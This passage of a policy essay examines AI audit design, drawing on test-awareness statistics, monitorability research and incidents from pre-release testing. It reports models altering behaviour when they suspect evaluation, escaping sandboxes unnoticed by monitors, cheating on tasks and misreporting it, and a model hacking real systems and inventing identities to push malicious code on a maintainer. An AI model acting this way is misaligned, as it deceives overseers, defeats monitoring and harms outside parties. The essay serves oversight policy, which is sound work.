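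A second test helps only if it catches dangerous models that the first one missed. Suppose the second test also catches half of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones, independently of the first. The chance that a model passing both is dangerous then falls to about 3%. If the same 50 dangerous models pass both tests, the chance stays at about 6%.

Nobody knows how often reviews of bills or tests of AI models miss problems. Court rulings reveal some of the rights problems that reviewers miss, and harmful incidents after release can reveal some of the dangers that AI tests miss. But incidents will probably reveal only a small part of what the tests missed, because a harmful ability can't cause an incident until someone uses it.

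### Models that recognise a test

A test will miss more of the dangerous models if they can recognise it and behave better as a result. In the example, if 60% of the dangerous models do this and the test still catches half of the others, it catches 20% of all dangerous models. The chance that a passing model is dangerous then rises from about 6% to about 9%.

In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. In one case, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

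A model that suspects a test may still behave as it would elsewhere, so the 96% does not measure how often the suspicion changed its behaviour. Anthropic comes closer to measuring this by using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to judge whether awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. It found this in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

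A model that treats its situation as unreal may behave worse than usual, as well as better, so a test can err in either direction. If the model breaks into a computer that it treats as part of an exercise, the test will overstate how dangerous it would be with a real customer. But the break-in could still do harm if the computer turned out to be real.

Anthropic rated the risk that Mythos 5.2 pursues aims its developer did not intend (misalignment) as low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed. The rating may well be right, but it rests partly on tests, and the model's awareness of being tested could have changed the results. Anthropic acknowledges in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and may have stronger hidden abilities.

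Developers therefore also rely on monitoring, in which another AI system reviews what a model does and the reasoning it writes down. Tests described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) suggest that this is getting harder too, because models can solve more difficult problems without writing down reasoning for a monitor to review. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models had solved this way would take about six minutes.

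AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a program can reach. The monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor also caught nearly all of the most complicated escapes. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

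These results come from deliberately weak conditions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful. But it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. The technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

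### Abilities that outgrow the tests

Ability tests also stop being informative when a model can do nearly everything in them. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June 2026. METR (2026) could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tasks, and said it would need to develop harder ones. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement relied partly on the trend among earlier models and on a little information from Anthropic.

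Harder tasks take longer to build. METR rates a task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it, so measuring a week-long task requires someone to spend a week on it. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The upper end of its estimate for one leading model was 2.3 times the central figure, even after METR had added tasks to narrow the range.

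In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update from November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks and tasks that need judgement and have no answer a computer can check. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For now, these results are reassuring about how far AI can take over AI research, but they depend on the graders' opinions, so they are harder to reproduce than a count of working programs.

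Cheating also makes the scores less reliable. AISI defines it as taking a shortcut that the task rules out, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI reads transcripts by hand to make sure cheating has not inflated its published results, but it warns that faster releases could leave outside evaluators too little time to do this.

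Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, so it tends to cause false alarms, whereas deliberate underperformance causes testers to miss dangerous abilities. Correcting for cheating could lead to more misses. For instance, if METR counts every suspicious success as a failure, it may throw out some that the model achieved without cheating.

### Tests that reached real systems

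In 2026 some tests caused the kind of harm they were meant to predict. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected the model to the open internet.

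Anthropic found three of the cases in July by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while collecting material to share with METR. The missed set contained a fourth case, from January, which came to light seven months later partly because the company was preparing for an outside review. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A Claude model read the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, so the result depends on how well Claude judges the behaviour of other Claude models.

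The AISI case was different because the internet access was deliberate. On 28 July AISI's security team saw data leaving a test system. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that the team reviewed 122 runs of one hacking challenge and found that in 10 of them a model had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In one run, Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a volunteer who maintained real software into accepting malicious code. The code was not accepted, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

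Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the behaviour in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. This probably overstates how often the public would see it, because AISI had switched off the safeguards that come with Anthropic's general release models and had asked the model to hack. But the rate was observed without a simulated honeypot. The testing took place in late July, after Mythos 5 had been released, so the finding came too late to inform the release decision.

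AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By the start of October, it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and resumed most of the work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause was sensible, but it meant AISI ran fewer of its most demanding tests for about two months.

### What outside testers found, and what developers changed

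METR's work before four releases in 2026 shows what outside testers can do with the access they get.

| Model | What METR had | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, June | Access to the model, 38 hard software tasks, a little background from Anthropic | No upper limit on the model's abilities |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The final model, a "railfree" version, the model's full written reasoning | Result depended on how METR treated cheating |
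| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Ten business days of access, scores on 212 benchmarks from Anthropic, a questionnaire, an interview | Evidence came mainly from Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | Ten business days of access, five tasks | No check on Anthropic's thresholds or on the model's alignment |

METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same set-up. This was a real finding about the model's behaviour, although the cheating spoiled the measurement METR had set out to make. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text before METR could publish it.

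Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries of Anthropic's September models before METR approved the final versions. METR worked on Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) under unpaid agreements. It had no fee to lose, which removes one of the problems that the Gujarat experiment dealt with, but it still needed Anthropic's permission to test the next model.

Anthropic gave American testing bodies early access to Mythos 5.1 but, for the first time, did not give it to AISI, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI did test a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 about two months later. A reviewer of draft laws could likewise be prevented from seeing a bill if access depended on the ministry's goodwill.

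It is hard to find a clear public example of a developer changing a model before release because of what an outside tester found. The best evidence of improvement is that AISI came to need more time to break safeguards, which it was working with the companies to strengthen. The companies might have made most of those improvements anyway, since they want to prevent misuse and the embarrassment it causes.

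The changes that followed the 2026 incidents are better documented. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes tighter containment, better monitoring and new practices for outside evaluators. The company also identified two faults in its models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and noted that it had described both in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes with each model. Anthropic's testing had therefore detected these faults before the incidents, but the company had not fixed them well enough, so better detection alone would not have helped much.

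### Models in use before release

Companies use their models internally before releasing them, and some models are never released. Employees may let a new model write code, run experiments and work on the company's own systems, where a mistake or a deliberate act could affect the next model. AISI warned in October that risks now emerge earlier, during development (AISI, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). AISI is not asking for binding requirements on developers.

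Anthropic seems to regard internal use as the greater danger. It claims in its August risk report that certain kinds of misalignment are unlikely to lead to catastrophic harm through external use, compared with internal use. The company reviews models before internal deployment, and its risk reports also cover unreleased models. A review triggered by release would start too late to cover internal use before release.

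Some problems have already occurred during internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It judged that the cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

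Outsiders can review a company's internal use of AI without waiting for a release. In the autumn of 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, with much more access than it usually gets before a release. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that the research was going about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. He strongly disagreed with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for that kind of risk. Anthropic sets the threshold itself and had updated it by August.

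Readers cannot easily settle the disagreement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have produced agreement.

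## How should an AI audit requirement be designed in light of this record?

Lawmakers who want to audit AI developers can learn from reviews of draft laws only where both kinds of review fail for the same reasons. Parliaments and AI companies differ in several ways, so some of the lessons do not apply to AI audits.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Corruption proofing is advisory almost everywhere because parliaments make the law and can overrule their reviewers. Companies don't have that power, so a legislature can require an AI developer to respond to an auditor's findings or wait for a certificate before release, as makers of medical devices already must. Hoppe's warning still applies, though, because an office that can block a release is worth bribing or lobbying.

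AI developers also differ from corrupt drafters in what they want. The Moldovan deputies behind the capital amnesty wanted the provisions that reviewers criticised, while no AI company wants its model to break into a stranger's computers. Most findings about a model should therefore be unintended mistakes, like a deadline that a drafter forgot to include, which reviews correct most easily. Developers' interests still conflict with reviewers' when a fix would delay a release or make the model less useful.

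A reviewer can read a whole bill, but a tester can only sample what a model does. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. A tester who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, it will do this about 100 times daily. Testers do have an advantage over corruption reviewers, because they can repeat a test and compare the answers.

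Models also change more easily than laws. An amendment leaves a written trace, but a model's behaviour can shift after an update or when a customer connects it to email or a payment system. Moldova's reviewers already struggle with drafts that change after review, and AI auditors will have the same problem more often. Parliament can repeal a bad law, and a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

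The lessons about who escapes review, when it happens and who pays for it are more likely to apply to AI audits than the numbers are, because those lessons concern the incentives of people who would rather not be reviewed. None of the numbers apply to AI audits. For example, Moldova's 63% acceptance rate does not show how often a developer will act on an auditor's finding.

### What triggers the audit, and who hires the auditor

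A company should not decide whether it needs an audit. Moldovan ministries, the European Commission and New York employers under Local Law 144 all had some freedom to decide that a review did not apply, and coverage suffered each time. The evidence comes from counts, not experiments, but it is fairly strong because the counts agree across very different systems.

The trigger for an audit should therefore be a fact that outsiders can check, such as annual revenue. Computing power is a less convenient trigger because the developer usually knows the figure, while others have to estimate it. However, a revenue trigger could miss a small company that builds a dangerous model. A public register of the companies and models covered would make missing audits visible.

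The review should also start before release. A sensible time is when a company first lets a new model act on the company's internal systems, since some of the unintended actions of 2026 happened during internal use. The evidence for this is thinner, consisting of a few incidents and the judgement of AISI and Anthropic.

The Gujarat experiment, which cut false reports by about 80%, is the best evidence in this record on who should appoint and pay the auditor. An AI regulator could copy it by choosing auditors from a licensed list, paying them from a levy on developers, and having a second team repeat some of the tests. Nobody knows which part of the experiment caused the reduction. Repeat tests would work better for hacking challenges, which have a checkable answer, than for judgements about a model's character.

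Current proposals mostly concern qualifications. In the opinion article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) calls for minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of assessors' work. She runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter entry rules. But she describes a real conflict of interest, in which a firm helps design a developer's safety controls and then assesses them.

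California moved in this direction in September 2026, when its governor signed two bills, CIO Dive reports. One creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency. The other sets out how third-party organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. A registry can exclude unqualified auditors, but a developer allowed to choose any registered auditor can still choose the most lenient one.

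### How deep the audit goes

Limited access restricts what an auditor can find. New York's auditors had trouble getting data from software vendors, and METR had only ten business days with each of two Anthropic models in September 2026. These examples show limits on auditors' work, but no study has measured how many more problems auditors find with better access.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The institute is a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. The table describes the lower two levels.

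| | AAL-1, limited assurance | AAL-2, moderate assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Typically a few weeks | At least months |
| Access to the model | Several versions and settings, through the interface that software developers use | Partial access to the inner workings, with all safeguards removable |
| Access to the company | A little non-public information about the model and related decisions | Safety documents, records of decisions and computing use, samples of training logs, past incidents, staff interviews |

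The higher levels extend to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. By these definitions, METR's September work on the two models was close to AAL-1.

The levels would stop a developer from presenting two weeks of testing as a thorough audit. But they describe only the auditor's effort and access, and an auditor can spend months inside a company and still miss the main problem. The scheme does not yet measure how often auditors find the faults that exist. A regulator could start to measure this by giving auditors a model with a planted fault and recording how many find it. The test would show only how well they find the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

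An AAL-2 audit takes too long to repeat for every model. Anthropic released at least four models between June and November 2026, so an audit lasting several months would often finish after the next release. A better design would audit the company thoroughly and continuously, and add a short test of each new model. The company audit would cover things that change slowly, such as who can overrule the safety team, and the short test would cover the model's abilities.

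The other influential proposal relies more on the developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposed an approach called "trust but verify", which shaped SB 53, California's frontier AI law. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this approach as a response to an "evidence dilemma": lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting leaves people exposed. Disclosure gives lawmakers evidence for better rules later.

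The argument is reasonable, but it depends on good checking, and the Carnegie report says that California must strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI. Disclosure produces useful evidence only if someone decides beforehand what question it should answer. Moldova has published detailed figures on its corruption proofing for years, but they still cannot show whether the reviews reduce corruption.

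### What must follow a finding

A duty to respond would require the developer to answer each serious finding in writing by a deadline and give reasons for any refusal. The evidence for such a duty is weak. South Korea's agencies must explain refusals to its anti-corruption commission, but no study has isolated the effect of this requirement. The case for the duty is that it would add little burden and that a written refusal shows the company considered the finding. The answer should be due before release, when the developer can still change the model easily.

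The evidence for publication is somewhat better, though most of it comes from single cases. Lithuanian journalists and protesters could quote the anti-corruption agency's objections, and Britain's energy department cleared its overdue reviews after public criticism. But in New York, some employers paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The auditor should therefore send the full report to the regulator and write the public summary, and the regulator should keep all the summaries in one place. The American government has set a poor example. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that officials had by 1 August finished a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models but would not say whether they would publish it.

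The hardest choice is whether to give someone the power to hold a release. Lithuania's president vetoed three laws that their drafters had refused to change, and Slovakia's ministries mostly abandoned an early check once it became voluntary. These cases suggest that a reviewer's objections have more effect when someone can enforce them. But the power to block a product does not help reviewers find its faults. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) obtained the certificate it needed to sell its fraudulent breast implants.

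False alarms would be common too. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 new models, a regulator that held every model the test flagged would stop 50 dangerous ones and 90 safe ones. A flag should therefore start a short hold for further testing, which the regulator can extend only by giving written reasons. A public authority rather than the auditor should make that decision, because an auditor who could delay a client's release would come under much more pressure than one who only writes a report.

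The law must also specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. If the developer may then release the model, an understaffed regulator will approve many models by doing nothing. If the developer must keep waiting, the same regulator will block harmless models for months. A hold that expires unless the regulator renews it seems the better starting point for most models. For a model that people can download and keep, a hold that lasts until the regulator approves release is easier to defend, because the developer could not correct a mistake after release.

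### After the first audit

Reviews of draft laws show that one review is not enough. Late amendments can escape Ukraine's single required review, and researchers found no follow-up audit for about half of the New York employers they checked. This evidence supports repeat reviews but does not show how often they should happen.

Scheduled audits are not enough for AI, since a model can gain a dangerous ability the week after its audit. New tools, wider access to outside systems and large jumps in test scores should also trigger a review, and the law should list such events so that developers cannot call every change minor. Desai welcomes a new service from an accountants' association and an AI certification company that retests AI agents every quarter. Auditors should make some visits without warning, which would have made PIP's fraud harder to hide.

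Finally, somebody should compare each serious incident with the last audit before it. Court rulings already make this possible for human rights reviews, but anti-corruption agencies have hardly begun to do it. It would be easier for AI regulators to start, because American state laws already require developers to report critical safety incidents.

For each incident, the regulator would ask where the chain broke:

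- Did anyone audit the model or system involved?
- Did the auditor test for this kind of behaviour, and did the test reveal it?
- If it did, what did the developer change?
- Did the same behaviour return after the change?

Anthropic's four break-ins during hacking exercises would fall under the third question, because its own testing had already revealed the faults. The answers would come from a small and unusual set of cases, since many dangers never cause a reported incident. Even so, the answers would show whether to spend the next year's money on better tests or on making developers act on the results of existing ones.

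### Illinois and the White House accord

Among American instruments, Illinois's SB 315 and the White House accord come closest to a general audit of frontier developers, but neither follows the record on many of these choices.

| Design choice | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Revenue and computing power | Voluntary signature |
| Who appoints and pays | Developer | Company |
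| Access | What the auditor reasonably needs | Not specified |
| Written response | Not required | Not specified, but a board committee should see that problems are fixed |
| Publication | Summary and redacted report | Not specified |
| Power to hold a release | None | None |
| Repeat review | Every year | No interval |
| Comparison with incidents | None, though the state receives incident reports | None |

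The strongest part of SB 315 is its trigger, because a developer cannot avoid the audit by declaring its own model safe. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, it also requires the company's framework to cover outside evaluations and the risks of internal use, so an auditor can check whether the promised tests took place. Employees get protected ways to report safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. That could matter as much as the audit, since a tip-off and a surgeon's letters exposed PIP.

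An audit is most likely to become box-ticking in its choice of standard, because the auditor measures the developer against promises in a framework that the developer wrote. The simplest fix would be to have the auditor also state whether the framework is adequate, and why. Auditors would disagree about that, but their reasons would be public, and developers would find it harder to hide a lax framework behind a finding of full compliance.

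Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls are working, which is a better question. Mascellino reports that these controls should monitor models during training as well as deployment, so the accord covers training, which a release-based review would miss. The outside auditor and the teams that run the controls report to an independent committee of the company's board.

The accord is most likely to become box-ticking in the hiring of auditors. By 31 January, each company is to form an internal team, hire an auditor, announce a roadmap for technical controls, set minimum internal standards and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. A company could do all five before any auditor had examined a model. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies could fix much of this by publishing each auditor's name, the scope of the work and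 the date of the first report.

Desai adds that the accord does not say who qualifies as an auditor or what independence means, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different assessments. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a blog post from the free-market Cato Institute, Londono (2026) thinks the accord is in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but leaves questions unanswered.

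The accord may yet become law, since its text allows that codifying the steps may make sense over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Until then, it relies on what President Trump called a morally binding promise, which will need a good deal of outside attention to last.

### Objections to mandatory audits

Critics of audits worry most about false reassurance, and the record supports that worry. Certificates for building products became marketing tools before the Grenfell fire, and Desai warns that customers may mistake a narrow assessment for an endorsement of the whole system. Putting the assurance level and a list of what the auditor did not examine on the first page would help careful readers, but it would do little for customers who see only an advertisement that mentions an audit. Regulators could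 forbid such advertisements. Legislators should not protect audited companies from lawsuits, because even a weak audit would then shield a company from liability.

There may also be too few good auditors. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems partly because standards and national authorities were not ready, and six large companies now want auditors by the end of December. Desai says that technical testers understand models and assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, but neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. The field is small enough that people move quickly between organizations. Of the thirteen people who wrote *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic and another now works for California's emergency services office. A member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves don't suggest misconduct, but they make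 auditors' independence harder to guarantee.

Supporters can reply that an audit requirement would itself lead more organisations to offer audits. At least 11 organisations had produced published audits under New York City's Local Law 144 by late 2024, little more than a year after the city began to enforce it. But New York State's auditors later found many potential problems in the audits they checked. Starting with a handful of the largest developers would put less strain on the supply of good auditors than covering every company that uses AI.

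Delay is a fair objection to any review that can hold up a release. American regulators have waited more than two years for OIRA to finish reviewing a draft rule. Even OIRA's normal limit of 90 days would be long for AI, where a company may release its next model two or three months after the last. If auditors work inside the company during training, they can finish much of the review before the model is ready. The remaining delay still means that useful models reach people later, and nobody seems to have weighed that against the harm a review might prevent.

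Large firms can afford an audit more easily than small ones. A hypothetical $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million and 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. Large developers seem comfortable with the rules so far. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the three state laws' shared framework as the basis for a national standard. That framework does not include Illinois's audit, and OpenAI may simply prefer one set of rules to fifty. Illinois exempts smaller companies from its audit, and a levy in proportion to revenue would further reduce large firms' advantage. Both measures favour small firms but would reduce safety if a small firm builds a dangerous model.

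Companies also have some reason to fear leaks. An auditor at AAL-2 would learn how to remove a model's safeguards, and perhaps how a company trains its models. Illinois lets developers keep documents on their own premises and forbid note-taking. This protects secrets, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to defend a disputed finding months later. Letting auditors keep notes on a secure machine at the company would be safer. A regulator should also make the final decision on what the company may remove from the public report, because METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that the most sensitive evidence is often the most informative.

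Some critics would rather make developers pay for the harm they cause. Liability needs no auditors, and it gives a company a reason to look for dangers that no standard covers. It works less well for the disasters the new state laws address, because the company responsible might be unable to pay. Illinois, for example, counts $1 billion in property damage as catastrophic, but its audit duty begins at $500 million in annual revenue. Fear of lawsuits can also discourage testing, as it may have done with New York's bias audits. A law can reduce this problem by letting courts consider a company's testing, as Connecticut's does. Audits would also help people who sue, by recording what the developer knew and when.

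Others want to stop or slow AI development. *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), describes Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. Rugaber and colleagues note that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord and has also called for a slowdown. Audits can't fully address the campaign's concern. If tests miss many dangerous models, and a single miss could be catastrophic, even a well-designed audit would leave too much risk.

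But a slowdown would need audits too. Any government that agreed to slow down would want proof that its rivals had done the same, and its inspectors would need the records of computing use and training that an AAL-2 auditor examines.
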